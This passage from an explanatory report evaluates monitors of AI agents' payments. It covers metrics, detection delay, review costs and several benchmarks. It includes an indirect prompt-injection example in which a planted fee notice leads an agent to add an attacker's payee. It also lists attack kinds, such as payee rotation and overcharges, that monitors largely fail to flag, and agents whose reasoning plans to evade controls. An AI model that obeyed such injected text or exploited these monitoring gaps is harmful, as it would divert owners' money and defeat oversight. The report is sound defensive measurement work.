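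The ROC curve has an advantage when two tests contain different shares of bad payments, because neither of its axes depends on the base rate. Whichever curve they use, operators have to compare monitors at a false-positive rate they can handle. Srivastava and Paul, for example, found that the recall of one set of detectors rose from 26% to 69% when they raised the review budget from 1% to 20%.

### What counts as one case

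The ratios also depend on whether a case is a payment, a day, an agent or an episode (one continuous run of bad behaviour). Suppose ten purchasing agents make 8,000 payments over 20 days. A thief controls one agent for five days and makes eight bad payments a day. The monitor flags four of these 40 payments, on two of the five days. It also raises two false alarms on each of eight honest agents, every one on a different day.

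| Unit | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 7,960 (0.2%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| One agent's day | 2 of 5 (40%) | 16 of 195 (8%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Agent | 1 of 1 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Counting by payment, the monitor's recall is close to zero, but it flags few legitimate payments. If each agent is counted once instead, the monitor catches the only thief but also flags almost every honest agent. Recall is also 100% when counting by episode, since there is only one theft episode and the monitor detects it, but there is no obvious false-positive rate because acceptable behaviour does not divide naturally into episodes.

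The unit counted should match the decision that follows a flag. An operator that blocks single payments should count payments, and one that suspends the agent should count agents. Fawcett and Provost, whose system judged whole days of calls, counted days. They labelled a day fraudulent only if it contained at least five minutes of fraudulent calls, and discarded days with one to four minutes because many of those labels were probably wrong. Discarding those days makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the hardest cases from the test.

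Researchers who monitor disease outbreaks face the same choice. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* reports both recall per day, which is the probability of recognising each day of an outbreak, and recall per outbreak, which requires only one correct alarm during the outbreak. For any single outbreak, recall per outbreak is always at least as high as recall per day, so readers need to know which measure was used.

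### Counting time and money

Measures of how well a monitor detects slow drift should include how long detection takes. In the earlier example, spending rose by $5 a day, and no single payment marked the point where it became unacceptable. A monitor that flags this drift on day 24 and one that flags it on day 60 both have a recall of 100% for the episode, but the agent has spent an extra $1,500 by the first flag and $9,150 by the second.

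False alarms should also be counted per unit of time, as *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) recommends. A 1% false-positive rate gives the purchasing agent eight false alarms in a month of 800 payments, but it gives an agent that pays for data 20 times a second 720 an hour. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* converts daily false-alarm rates of 0.005 and 0.001 into about one false alarm every six months and one every three years. For agents, false alarms per agent per month is a convenient measure, since an operator can multiply it by the number of agents to estimate the reviewers' workload.

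Detection delay is harder to average because an episode that the monitor misses has no delay. Suppose monitor A detects five of ten episodes, each after two days. Monitor B detects the same five after two days and the other five after 12 days. A's average delay for the episodes it detects is two days and B's is seven, although B is clearly better.

*Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* handles this by assigning a delay of 28 days to every outbreak that the method misses. A's average then becomes 15 days. The assigned delay has to be long enough for this to work. If it were five days, A's average would be 3.5 days and A would still appear better than B.

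The money lost before the first flag depends on both the delay and the size of the payments. An operator can also express it as a share of the total loss, much as the decision-fusion study calculates the proportion of an outbreak's cases that have occurred by the time it is detected. If the $5 drift would otherwise have continued for 60 days, a flag on day 24 comes after 16% of the extra spending.

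To measure delay, the tester has to know when the change started. *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics* describes software that made the start known by adding a simulated epidemic to real medical records. It ran the detection method on the records with and without the epidemic. Alarms in the unaltered records counted as false. An alarm counted as true only if it occurred with the epidemic and not on the same day without it. The software repeated the test with the epidemic starting in different weeks of the year.

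The invented firm could do the same with a year of accepted payments, adding a $5 daily increase that starts in a different week each time. Comparing the monitor's alerts with and without the increase keeps the tester from counting a false alarm during the episode as a detection. The results still apply only to the kinds of drift the tester thought of adding.

### The activity-monitoring curve

Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, proposed the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve, which plots the average time to detection against the false-alarm rate. To draw it, a tester runs the monitor at several thresholds and plots a point for each. As *A Generalization of the AMOC Curve* notes, an ideal method would have no false alarms and a detection time of zero.

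The earlier CUSUM test, which adds up spending above a frozen mean after subtracting $50 a day, gives some points for the purchasing agent. The table converts the average run length between false alarms into a monthly rate, using 20 working days a month. The delays are for the $5 drift without random scatter.

| CUSUM limit | False alarms per agent per month | First flag | Extra spending by then |
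|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.29 | Day 20 | $1,050 |
| $300 | 0.17 | Day 21 | $1,155 |
| $400 | 0.06 | Day 23 | $1,380 |
| $500 | 0.02 | Day 24 | $1,500 |

Lowering the limit from $500 to $250 saves $450 per drift, but with 100 agents it raises false alarms from about two a month to 29. If each false alarm costs $5 to review, the lower limit pays for itself when the 100 agents have at least four such drifts a year. If investigating a possible drift costs $50, the lower limit pays for itself at about 36 drifts a year.

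Testers must decide how to treat alarms that come before the change. Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, count them as false alarms but also set the time to detection to zero if any occurred. A monitor that raised one false alarm in March and then missed a drift that began in June would have a detection time of zero. Testers can avoid this by counting only alarms raised after the change began as detections, and can also exclude alarms that occur without the change.

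*Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* plots delay against the yearly caseload as well as the false-alarm rate. An operator could also plot the money lost before the first flag instead of the delay in days. This would be more useful for comparing agents, since a day's delay may cost $1,000 for one agent and $50 for another.

### Point adjustment

Many researchers score anomaly detectors on time series, such as sensor readings, one point at a time. Point adjustment is a scoring rule that credits a detector with every point in an anomalous episode if it flags any of them. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives an example in which one flag in a seven-point episode is enough for a recall of 100%.

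The rule can make random flags look skilful. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 800 payments in a month, including one episode of 40 bad ones, and a monitor flags 5% of payments at random. On average it flags two bad payments and 38 acceptable ones. F1, the combined measure of precision and recall used earlier, is

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + false alarms + misses)

Without adjustment, F1 is 4 / (4 + 38 + 38) = 0.05. With adjustment, the two hits become 40 true flags and no misses, so F1 is 80 / (80 + 38) = 0.68. The random monitor has an 87% chance of flagging the episode at least once.

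*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports point-adjusted scores alongside others, with the usual justification that one industrial fault often affects many consecutive readings. This is a reasonable argument for counting the episode as detected, but the rule inflates scores because it counts one detected episode as 40 true flags while counting false alarms one by one. If the episode counted as one success, the random monitor would have one success against 38 false alarms, a precision of under 3%.

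A stricter version, PA%K, gives credit for the whole episode only if the monitor flags at least K% of the episode's points. With K at 20, the random monitor would have to flag at least eight of the 40 bad payments, which would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. But PA%K can also penalise a useful monitor. A monitor that flags only the first bad payment could let the operator stop the agent in time, yet it gets no credit for the rest of the episode.

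In a July 2026 preprint, Lyu tests whether PA%K and other replacements have solved the problem by running 12 scoring methods on the 250 series above and on five other collections. Lyu generates anomaly scores without information about where the anomalies are, for example from random noise, and calls a scoring method inflated on a series if, under that method, these scores reach at least 90% of the best real detector's result.

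With a single random attempt, every replacement metric performed reasonably well. The worst was affiliation F1, which rewards flags close in time to an anomaly and was inflated on 11% of the series. Reporting only the best of 41 attempts changed the results considerably.

| Scoring method | Inflated series, one attempt | Inflated series, best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 60% |
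| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

Point-adjusted F1 was inflated on about 76% of the series with the best of 41 attempts, so affiliation F1 was even easier to inflate than the method it was meant to improve on. Lyu attributes the difference between the two areas to how much they vary by chance. When a long series has one short anomaly, the area under the ROC curve varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can be high. Precision stays near the base rate, so luck has little effect on it.

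Even some precision-based scores were inflated on at least 25% of the series in one collection, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. Lyu compared the random scores with only six real detectors, and none of the tests used an agent's payments. The problem of choosing the best attempt also applies to monitoring these payments, so an operator who tries 41 settings and reports only the best one should say so.

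### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged payment is harmful, *L* the loss that a review could prevent or recover, and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing the payment costs *c* and saves *L* with probability *p*, so the expected gain is p × L − c. The operator should review the payment if this is positive, which means

p > c / L

For a $25 payment and a $5 review, the cut-off is 5 / 25 = 20%. For the $300 toner it is 1.7%.

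The payment company's monitor fails this test for $25 payments. Its 10,089 reviews would cost $50,445 and recover at most $2,250. At the same precision, the reviews would pay for themselves only if the recoverable loss on each bad payment were more than about $560.

The rule requires the probability of harm, which a deviation score does not give. An operator can convert scores to probabilities by grouping past payments with similar scores and finding the share that were harmful, but this requires a substantial record of harmful payments.

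The rule also assumes that the reviewer always recognises harm and can still recover the money. If the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful payments, the cut-off for the $25 payment doubles to 40%. If the payment has settled irreversibly, a review can't recover the money, but it may still be worthwhile because it can stop later payments. If it would prevent a hijacked agent from losing another $1,000 that day, the cut-off falls to 0.5%.

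Holding an acceptable payment may also have a cost, such as a late delivery. If this cost is *w*, the rule becomes

p > (c + w) / (L + w)

When w is $2, the cut-off for the $25 payment rises from 20% to 26%. The rule also assumes a reviewer is available whenever a payment qualifies. If the reviewer has time for only ten reviews a day, they should start with the payments that have the highest expected gain.

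Fawcett and Provost used a similar cost model to compare telephone-fraud detectors. They estimated that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost $0.40 per minute of fraudulent calls.

| Detector | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Best single monitor from their system | 89% | $7,940 |
| Alarm on unusually high usage | 88% | $6,938 |
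| Their complete system | 92% | $5,403 |

The high-usage detector made slightly more errors than the best single monitor but cost about $1,000 less, probably because it was better at catching the frauds with the most airtime. Fawcett and Provost warn that its true cost may be higher, because its false alarms would affect the best customers, and annoying them could cost far more than the $5 assumed for each false alarm.

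### Late and missing labels

All these measures require labels recording which payments were bad, and labels often arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a "blind period" between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. In card fraud this period lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't authorise.

Late labels can make recall look too high and precision too low. Suppose 100 of last month's payments were bad, and the monitor flagged 70 of them along with 100 acceptable ones. So far people have reported only 60 of the bad payments, including 50 that the monitor flagged. If the operator treats everything else as acceptable, recall appears to be 50 / 60 = 83% when it is really 70%, and precision appears to be 50 / 170 = 29% when it is really 41%.

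Waiting to collect data allows more fraud to come to light, so Fawcett and Provost delayed collecting theirs by two weeks. In the meantime, an operator can watch for changes in the payments themselves. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. The monitoring detected every simulated drift that changed the transactions' features, but it missed drift that changed which transactions were fraudulent but left their features the same. The seller who starts delivering a cheaper grade of paper at the usual price creates this kind of change.

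Labels can also be wrong. In Fawcett and Provost's data, some legitimate calls were labelled as fraud because the telephone company and the customer settled on a range of dates for the fraud, and the company usually accepted the customer's wider range if they disagreed.

Selective labels are a separate problem. If reviewers examine only flagged payments, the operator can calculate precision but not recall, because nobody checks the unflagged payments for missed anomalies. An operator that blocks every flagged payment may also never find out whether the goods would have arrived as promised.

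Reviewing a random sample of unflagged payments can reveal misses, but it is inefficient when misses are rare. Suppose the payment company checks 1,000 of its unflagged payments and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, the true share of bad payments is below 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Among roughly 990,000 unflagged payments, there could still be nearly 3,000 misses, although the true number in the example is ten. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold should find more of them, but the operator then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the total.

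### Tests that give away the answer

Tuning a threshold on the same attacks used to measure recall overstates recall. If an operator tries 20 useless settings on a test with five bad episodes, and each setting independently has an even chance of catching each episode, there is a 98% chance that at least one setting catches four or five. Srivastava and Paul avoid this by setting thresholds only on clean training traffic and measuring recall on separate traffic.

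Randomly splitting payments into training and test data can also leak information from the future. Suppose a fraudulent payee receives 40 payments over a month. A random split puts about half of them in the training data, so a program can learn that the payee is fraudulent and then easily detect the other half. In real use, the program would have had no example of this payee when the theft began.

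Choosing a baseline's training days at random can hide a gradual change. If spending starts at $1,000 a day and rises by $5 a day for 60 days, a monitor that learns from a random half of those days will have a mean of about $1,150. Spending on the last day is then only $150 above the mean, although it is $300 above the starting level.

Splitting the data by time avoids both problems. The firm could build the baseline from January to June, set the threshold on July and August, and test on September once the labels have arrived. Fawcett and Provost kept training and test accounts separate, which prevents a detector from recognising customers from the training data. With that precaution alone, however, the detector could still be trained on later cases of a fraud scheme and tested on earlier ones.

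The labelling process can leave traces in the data. Fawcett and Provost's program learned that a cell-site value of zero was a very strong sign of fraud. The telephone company explained that refunding a fraudulent call sometimes erased or replaced fields in its record. The value appeared only after someone had identified the fraud, so it would have been useless for detecting new cases. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed every record that contained them.

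Simulated attacks can contain accidental clues, such as being longer than ordinary sessions. Srivastava and Paul checked for this by training a program on details that their detectors may not use, including the number of actions in a session. The program could not distinguish any type of attack from clean traffic, so it is less likely that the detectors succeed by exploiting such clues.

### Several detectors together

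When several detectors run together, as in the earlier example from Srivastava and Paul, the total number of false alarms depends on how much their flags overlap. Seven detectors at 10% could flag as little as 10% of acceptable payments if they always chose the same ones, or as much as 70% if they never did. If *n* independent detectors each have a false-positive rate of *a*, the combined rate is

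1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If seven detectors were independent, each could flag only about 1.5% to keep the combined rate at 10%. Real detectors partly overlap, so a single threshold on their combined score is more accurate. The operator must set that threshold again after adding or changing a detector.

Requiring at least two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. With seven independent detectors, each with a 10% false alarm rate, the combined rate falls from 52% to 15%. This rule suits harms that leave several signs, such as a hijacking that changes both the payees and the pace of payments. It would miss the duplicate paper invoice, because only the detector that compares invoice numbers can detect it.

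## Results of tests on agents' payments

Srivastava and Paul's benchmark, Agentic Commerce Bench, measures false alarms and recall on simulated payments by agents. It covers twenty kinds of attack, including structuring, bursts of payments and overcharging by a genuine seller.

### How the benchmark works

Srivastava and Paul based the simulation on production records. They grouped 1,647 operations that services sell to agents into eight categories and measured the median, spread and fifth percentile of prices in each category. The fifth percentile serves as a price floor. All eight medians are between $0.005 and $0.02. They used records of 1,068 settlements to set what happens in the simulation after an agent pays, including how often payments fail.

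A program uses these figures to generate sessions. Each session is a series of actions by one agent, and each action includes the agent's stated reasoning, the payment details and the outcome. The program builds every attack on a clean session. In an overcharge, for example, the seller takes between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quoted price, a range that overlaps with honest price changes.

The monitor combines seven checks on payments into one risk score. Srivastava and Paul ran it on clean training sessions and set two thresholds, one to flag at most 10% of sessions for review and one to block about 1%. They then tested it on 3,000 other sessions, of which 1,821 were clean, 646 contained attacks and 533 contained accidental losses such as double payments.

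The monitor flagged 6.5% of the clean test sessions. If the purchasing agent ran one session a day, that would be a false alarm about every 15 working days. The rate is below the 10% budget because the risk scores take only certain values, and Srivastava and Paul chose a threshold that stayed under the budget. They repeated the procedure twice with new agents and traffic, and the monitor flagged 7.6% and 7.2% of clean sessions. In these repeats it blocked 1.9% and 1.5% of clean sessions, more than the intended 1%, because any stricter threshold would have blocked nothing.

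The table gives the results for 13 of the 20 kinds of attack.

| Attack | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's claimed identity is false | 31 | 100% |
| A seller exploits retries to be paid twice | 28 | 100% |
| Someone reuses a payment's idempotency key | 23 | 96% |
| A payment exceeds the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Payments rise in small steps (ratcheting) | 26 | 89% |
| The agent's reasoning contains a plan to evade controls | 29 | 72% |
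| Structuring | 30 | 53% |
| A seller adds charges bit by bit (drip pricing) | 40 | 43% |
| Velocity | 37 | 11% |
| Someone substitutes a different payee | 35 | 6% |
| A seller delivers a cheaper grade | 25 | 4% |
| Overcharge | 36 | 3% |
| The agent rotates among payees | 27 | 0% |

Srivastava and Paul classify detection of eight of the twenty kinds as no better than chance, meaning the monitor flagged them no more often than clean sessions. These eight are the last four in the table plus purchases outside the agent's field, purchases disguised as another service, price discrimination and invented fees.

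Even at the better detection rates, most flags would be false alarms if attacks were rare. Overall recall was 44% at the 10% budget. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, about one flagged session in 150 would contain one.

### Why recall differs so much

The two perfect scores come from simple tests. The identity check compares the claimed payer with the authenticated one, and they always match in clean traffic. The monitor detects retry exploitation by checking for duplicate charges. This check cannot distinguish a dishonest seller from a faulty retry, so it also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice by accident.

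Srivastava and Paul attribute the results for over-limit payments, ratcheting and reused keys to thresholds fitted to each agent's own spending. The 89% for ratcheting covers steps within a single session, which ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, so it need not contradict the earlier finding that small steps are hard to detect. It also does not show how well the monitor would detect spending that rises by $5 a day for 60 days.

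They also ran every detector twice, once clearing the history after each session and once keeping each agent's history across sessions. The results agreed to three decimal places for every attack. They present this as evidence that the detectors do not rely on session identifiers, which production records usually lack. The agreement also implies that a longer history didn't help in this test, probably because each attack took place within a single session.

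Overcharges were hard to detect partly because honest prices vary so much. Fitting the price check to the 10% budget set its tolerance at 1.45 times the quote, and catching more overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. But this variation does not fully explain the 3% recall. If the simulated overcharges were spread evenly between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote, about 45% of them would exceed the tolerance. A high price alone may not have raised the combined risk score enough to trigger a flag.

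Srivastava and Paul included the cheaper grade as a control because it cannot be detected from payment records. As expected, the monitor flagged it about as often as clean traffic.

The paper gives no specific reason for the results on velocity, structuring and payee rotation, so these explanations are inferences. Honest agents in the simulation often retry failed payments, which creates bursts that resemble velocity attacks. The benchmark also ensures that the number of payments in a session doesn't reveal an attack, although a velocity monitor would normally use that count. In payee rotation, each payment follows the rules, so a monitor would have to track how many different payees the agent uses. Structuring may be easier to detect because splitting a purchase can produce several similar payments just below the limit.

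Some of these attacks would be easier to detect on other payment systems. x402 doesn't bind sellers to their quotes, but a checkout system can attach the quote to the order so that a monitor can compare it with the final charge. Srivastava and Paul expect this to let monitors check for overcharging, but they have no agent traffic from such a system to test it. They also expect reversible payments to create a new risk, because an agent's owner could falsely claim that a purchase was unauthorised.

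### Reviewing payments worth less than a cent

Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, which is 143 times their median payment of $0.007. Even if a payment of that size is certainly fraudulent, reviewing it costs more than it can save unless the review also prevents later losses.

Srivastava and Paul estimated the total cost of running the monitor on the test traffic, including reviews and missed losses. The total was roughly $130 for payments worth about $18, though their paper also gives it as $138. Even at $0.10 per review, the total would be about $24, still more than the payments were worth.

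The result depends on the size of the payments. In the table, a review always costs $1 and the monitor's error rates stay the same.

| Median payment | Total cost as a multiple of the payments' value |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Above about $0.50, missed losses account for most of the cost. The remaining 21% is probably too high for real traffic, because more than a fifth of the test sessions contain attacks. Reviewing individual payments is affordable for the purchasing agent, whose payments average $25.

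For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul recommend reviewing the agent once enough evidence has accumulated. At $0.007 a payment, the earlier data-buying agent spends $504 an hour. If there is a 1% chance that someone has hijacked it, and a review would stop the losses an hour sooner, the expected saving is about $5. This justifies a $1 review, although no single payment would. Srivastava and Paul leave open how much evidence should trigger such a review.

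### How far to trust the benchmark

The results for individual kinds of attack are imprecise. With about 30 sessions for each, the 95% margin of error is up to 19 percentage points, so the true recall for structuring could be from about a third to nearly three quarters. The monitor caught four of the 37 velocity attacks. A monitor that flagged sessions at random, at the 6.5% rate at which the real one flagged clean sessions, would catch at least four about 22% of the time. Velocity may therefore belong with the eight attacks for which Srivastava and Paul classify detection as no better than chance.

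The production data also come from very few customers. Six agents made all the settlements, and one of them made 81.6%. The median payment and the 20.3% failure rate could mostly reflect that one customer's habits. The small size of the payments is less doubtful because the catalogue prices are similarly low. For this reason, Srivastava and Paul compared simulated prices with the catalogue instead of the settlements. The simulated prices differed from those in 1,644 production payment requests by at most a factor of 1.8 at any point in the distribution.

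The same people wrote the attacks and the detector, which their company makes, so they could have produced attacks that suited it. To guard against this, they required each attack's main feature to overlap with clean traffic, so that no single threshold could perfectly separate attacks from clean traffic. They also checked that the benchmark could distinguish better detectors from worse ones by testing five versions of their monitor that kept 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its signal, and the benchmark ranked them correctly. This makes the low scores more believable, but it does not show that the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

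Many of the results reflect poorly on Srivastava and Paul's own monitor, which makes simple self-promotion less likely. But Gordon AI could still benefit from evidence that existing tools are inadequate. In the benchmark, garak, a security scanner that checks for attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions, scored zero on four kinds of attack involving the agent's reasoning, although it detected an example of the attacks it was built for. The code and a set of simulated sessions are public, so other researchers can repeat the main tests, but Srivastava and Paul withheld the software that generates attacks adapted to a particular monitor.

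### The Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System

Ogunsusi measured how much payment history improves fraud detection. The Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System combines a fraud score with checks on an agent's identity, spending limit and permitted scope. It then approves a payment, sends it for review or rejects it.

The tests used about 1.3 million synthetic card payments, of which 7,506 were fraudulent. Ogunsusi added 1,422 simulated agents and five kinds of attack. The behavioural features included the amount compared with the customer's past spending, the time since the previous payment and the customer's history with the merchant. These features used only earlier payments, so later ones could not affect a payment's score.

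| Features | Mean F1 over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 52.12% |
| With behavioural features | 67.49% |
| With behavioural and agent-specific features | 69.46% |

History raised F1 by about 15 percentage points, and the agent-specific features added another two; both gains were statistically significant. However, the data simulate people using cards, and Ogunsusi attached agents to those payments afterwards. The improvement therefore mainly shows the value of history for simulated cardholders, whose habits may be more or less regular than an agent's.

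The overall F1 level is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of four machine-learning methods, the same method reached an F1 of 78.61%, higher than any result in the table. Ogunsusi doesn't explain the difference. That comparison split payments randomly instead of by date, which may have inflated its result.

The results for individual attacks look much better.

| Simulated attack | Detected |
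|---|---|
| Misuse of delegated authority | 100% |
| Activity outside the permitted scope | 100% |
| Abnormal behaviour | 99.77% |
| Impersonation of an agent | 99.73% |
| A compromised agent with valid credentials | 72.27% |

The two perfect scores probably follow from the design of the test. Ogunsusi defines a scope violation as activity outside the agent's permitted scope, and the system rejects any payment whose record shows such activity. It also automatically rejects payments with invalid delegation. If the simulation marked these attacks in the same fields that the system reads, the 100% only confirms that the rules work. The paper does not describe how the simulation set those fields, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. In practice, someone would first have to determine whether a purchase was within scope, for example whether an order for eight heaters counts as "office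 supplies".

The system approved 27.29% of payments from compromised agents. This result is more informative because these agents have valid credentials, so the system has to rely on their behaviour. The detection rate still depends on how much the simulated attacks changed that behaviour, and a careful attacker might change it less.

Other simulated payment data have contained misleading clues. In PaySim, a set of synthetic payments, account balances gave fraud away. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that after this clue was removed, an ordinary model that used the payment fields still performed best on the full test set. Features describing networks of accounts helped with fraud rings, but the researchers had added those rings themselves. They call for tests on real payments split by date.

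### Checking actions against the task

A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with what the user asked it to do. This is useful against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 simulated sequences of agent actions for testing such monitors. In one, a bank customer asks an agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns a false policy notice, and the agent adds the attacker's address as a payment recipient. The monitor can detect this without any payment history, because the customer never asked for a new recipient and the address is not among the customer's contacts.

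A language model generated the sequences, and the labels show which step contains the hidden instruction and which actions serve the attacker. The collection also includes attacks that the agent resisted and harmless requests that look suspicious. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the same model to check the finished data, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless but suspicious-looking sequences, mainly because of their wording. A hand check of 1,200 sequences from all categories found 99.6% of the labels correct.

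In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) then trained a small neural network on these sequences. The network reads the text of each step and checks whether the agent contacted anyone outside the user's known contacts. They tested it on 1,722 sequences based on tasks that did not appear in training, and compared it with a simple model that used suspicious keywords, outside contacts and similar clues.

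| Result | Simple model | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks detected | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Attacks in which the agent soon recovered | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Attacks in which the agent acted later | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Resisted attacks wrongly flagged | 17.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary harmless sequences wrongly flagged | 9.0% | 1.5% |

In the banking tasks, DriftNet detected 95.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other sequences. These figures may be too high because of a flaw in the data. The programs that generated different categories of sequences often created separate sets of fictional users, so a user's name could indicate whether an attack was present. On *AgentDrift*'s original test split, a program that only looked up the user's details classified 96.9% of banking sequences correctly. On the split used for DriftNet, the same method classified 86.9% of sequences correctly across all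 five fields.

DriftNet reads names as part of the text, so it could have used this clue. The clue cannot explain how, in 98.7% of attacks, it found the exact step containing the hidden instruction, because a user's name does not identify a step. However, that step's position is fairly predictable in the data, usually second or third. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend new tests with anonymised names or users who never appear in training.

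These percentages are not directly comparable with Srivastava and Paul's because the two tests contain different attacks.

| Payment by the purchasing agent | Comparison with history | Comparison with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heaters that the manager requested | Flag | No flag |
| A familiar payee receives a usual amount because of a hidden instruction | No flag | Flag |
| Paper costs $32.50 instead of $25 | Probably no flag | Flag only if the task includes a price limit |
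| Approved orders gradually become larger | Flag with a suitable frozen reference | No flag |

Checking against the task requires a reliable record of the user's request. DriftNet also requires a list of known contacts, so it could flag the purchasing agent's payment to a new but honest toner supplier. When Srivastava and Paul used a language model to judge agents' written reasoning, it detected only 5% of cases where the stated intention did not match the payment, because it could not read the payment itself. A monitor needs both the reasoning and the payment record to find these mismatches.

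### AI investigators and slow campaigns

An operator could ask an AI system to investigate an agent after a monitor flags it. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models investigate alerts in simulated companies. Its 74 attack scenarios range from single actions to campaigns lasting several days or longer. The records also include harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as a late-night session or a login during a trip. Each investigation starts with an alert that identifies something suspicious, so the test does not measure how often an AI system would notice an attack without one.

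Amouyal and colleagues measure event recall, the share of the attack's recorded events that the investigator retrieves. They also measure findings recall, the share of the expected conclusions that appear in the final report, as judged by a language model. They checked 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98. For indicators such as email and internet addresses, they measure precision, the share of indicators named in the report that belong to the attack.

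With GPT-5.5, investigators retrieved about 97% of events in attacks lasting hours. In the longer campaigns, they retrieved 82% in one simulated company and 86% in the other. Indicator precision ranged from 61% to 72% across five ways of organising the investigation, so roughly three or four in ten of the named addresses were wrong. An operator who automatically blocked every address in such a report would also block innocent ones.

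Slow invoice fraud, in which an attacker uses legitimate-looking emails over several weeks to divert payments, was especially difficult. The investigators retrieved 37% to 76% of the events and reached 38% to 75% of the expected conclusions, depending on how the investigation was organised. Amouyal and colleagues found that they usually identified the first suspicious event but failed to follow the later activity.

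The investigators also had trouble with employees who stole data using valid credentials. When an employee downloaded many files before resigning, the investigators retrieved only 50% to 66% of the events. No single download proves theft, so an investigator has to compare the amount and timing of the downloads with the employee's normal behaviour. The same problem arises with a compromised agent when each of its payments is permitted.

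In a separate test, tripling the amount of harmless but suspicious activity lowered event recall only from 91% to 90% and indicator precision from 69% to 67%. This suggests that extra noise was not the main reason for the failures. A written history of how the agent's payments changed might help an investigator follow a slow campaign, but *LEGION* did not test this.

### Tests on real payments

None of these studies tested a monitor on real agents' payments as they happened, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a trial. Public blockchain records are a poor substitute. Ling and colleagues point out that these records do not show who controls a payment, and that an interested party can create large numbers of x402 payments at almost no cost. A rising number of payments may therefore reflect staged activity instead of real purchases by agents.

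According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), x402 payments in the stablecoin USDC look the same on the blockchain as other transfers that use the same authorisation method. A count of these transfers therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of x402 payments. It also cannot show whether the owner authorised a purchase or whether the owner received what the agent paid for.

An operator has better records, including the agent's instructions and deliveries. Srivastava and Paul's software can score actions without blocking them, so an operator could use it to measure false alarms on live traffic. They have also published a small sample of production traffic with identifying details removed.

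Measuring recall on real attacks would take much longer. Srivastava and Paul calculate that they would need 97 sessions for each kind of attack to reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack and all twenty kinds were equally common, an operator would need about 1.9 million sessions. A firm with 1,000 purchasing agents, each working one session a day, would need almost eight years to collect them. The firm could get results sooner by adding simulated attacks to copies of its real payment records. The false-alarm rate would then come from real traffic, but the recall would still apply only to simulated attacks.
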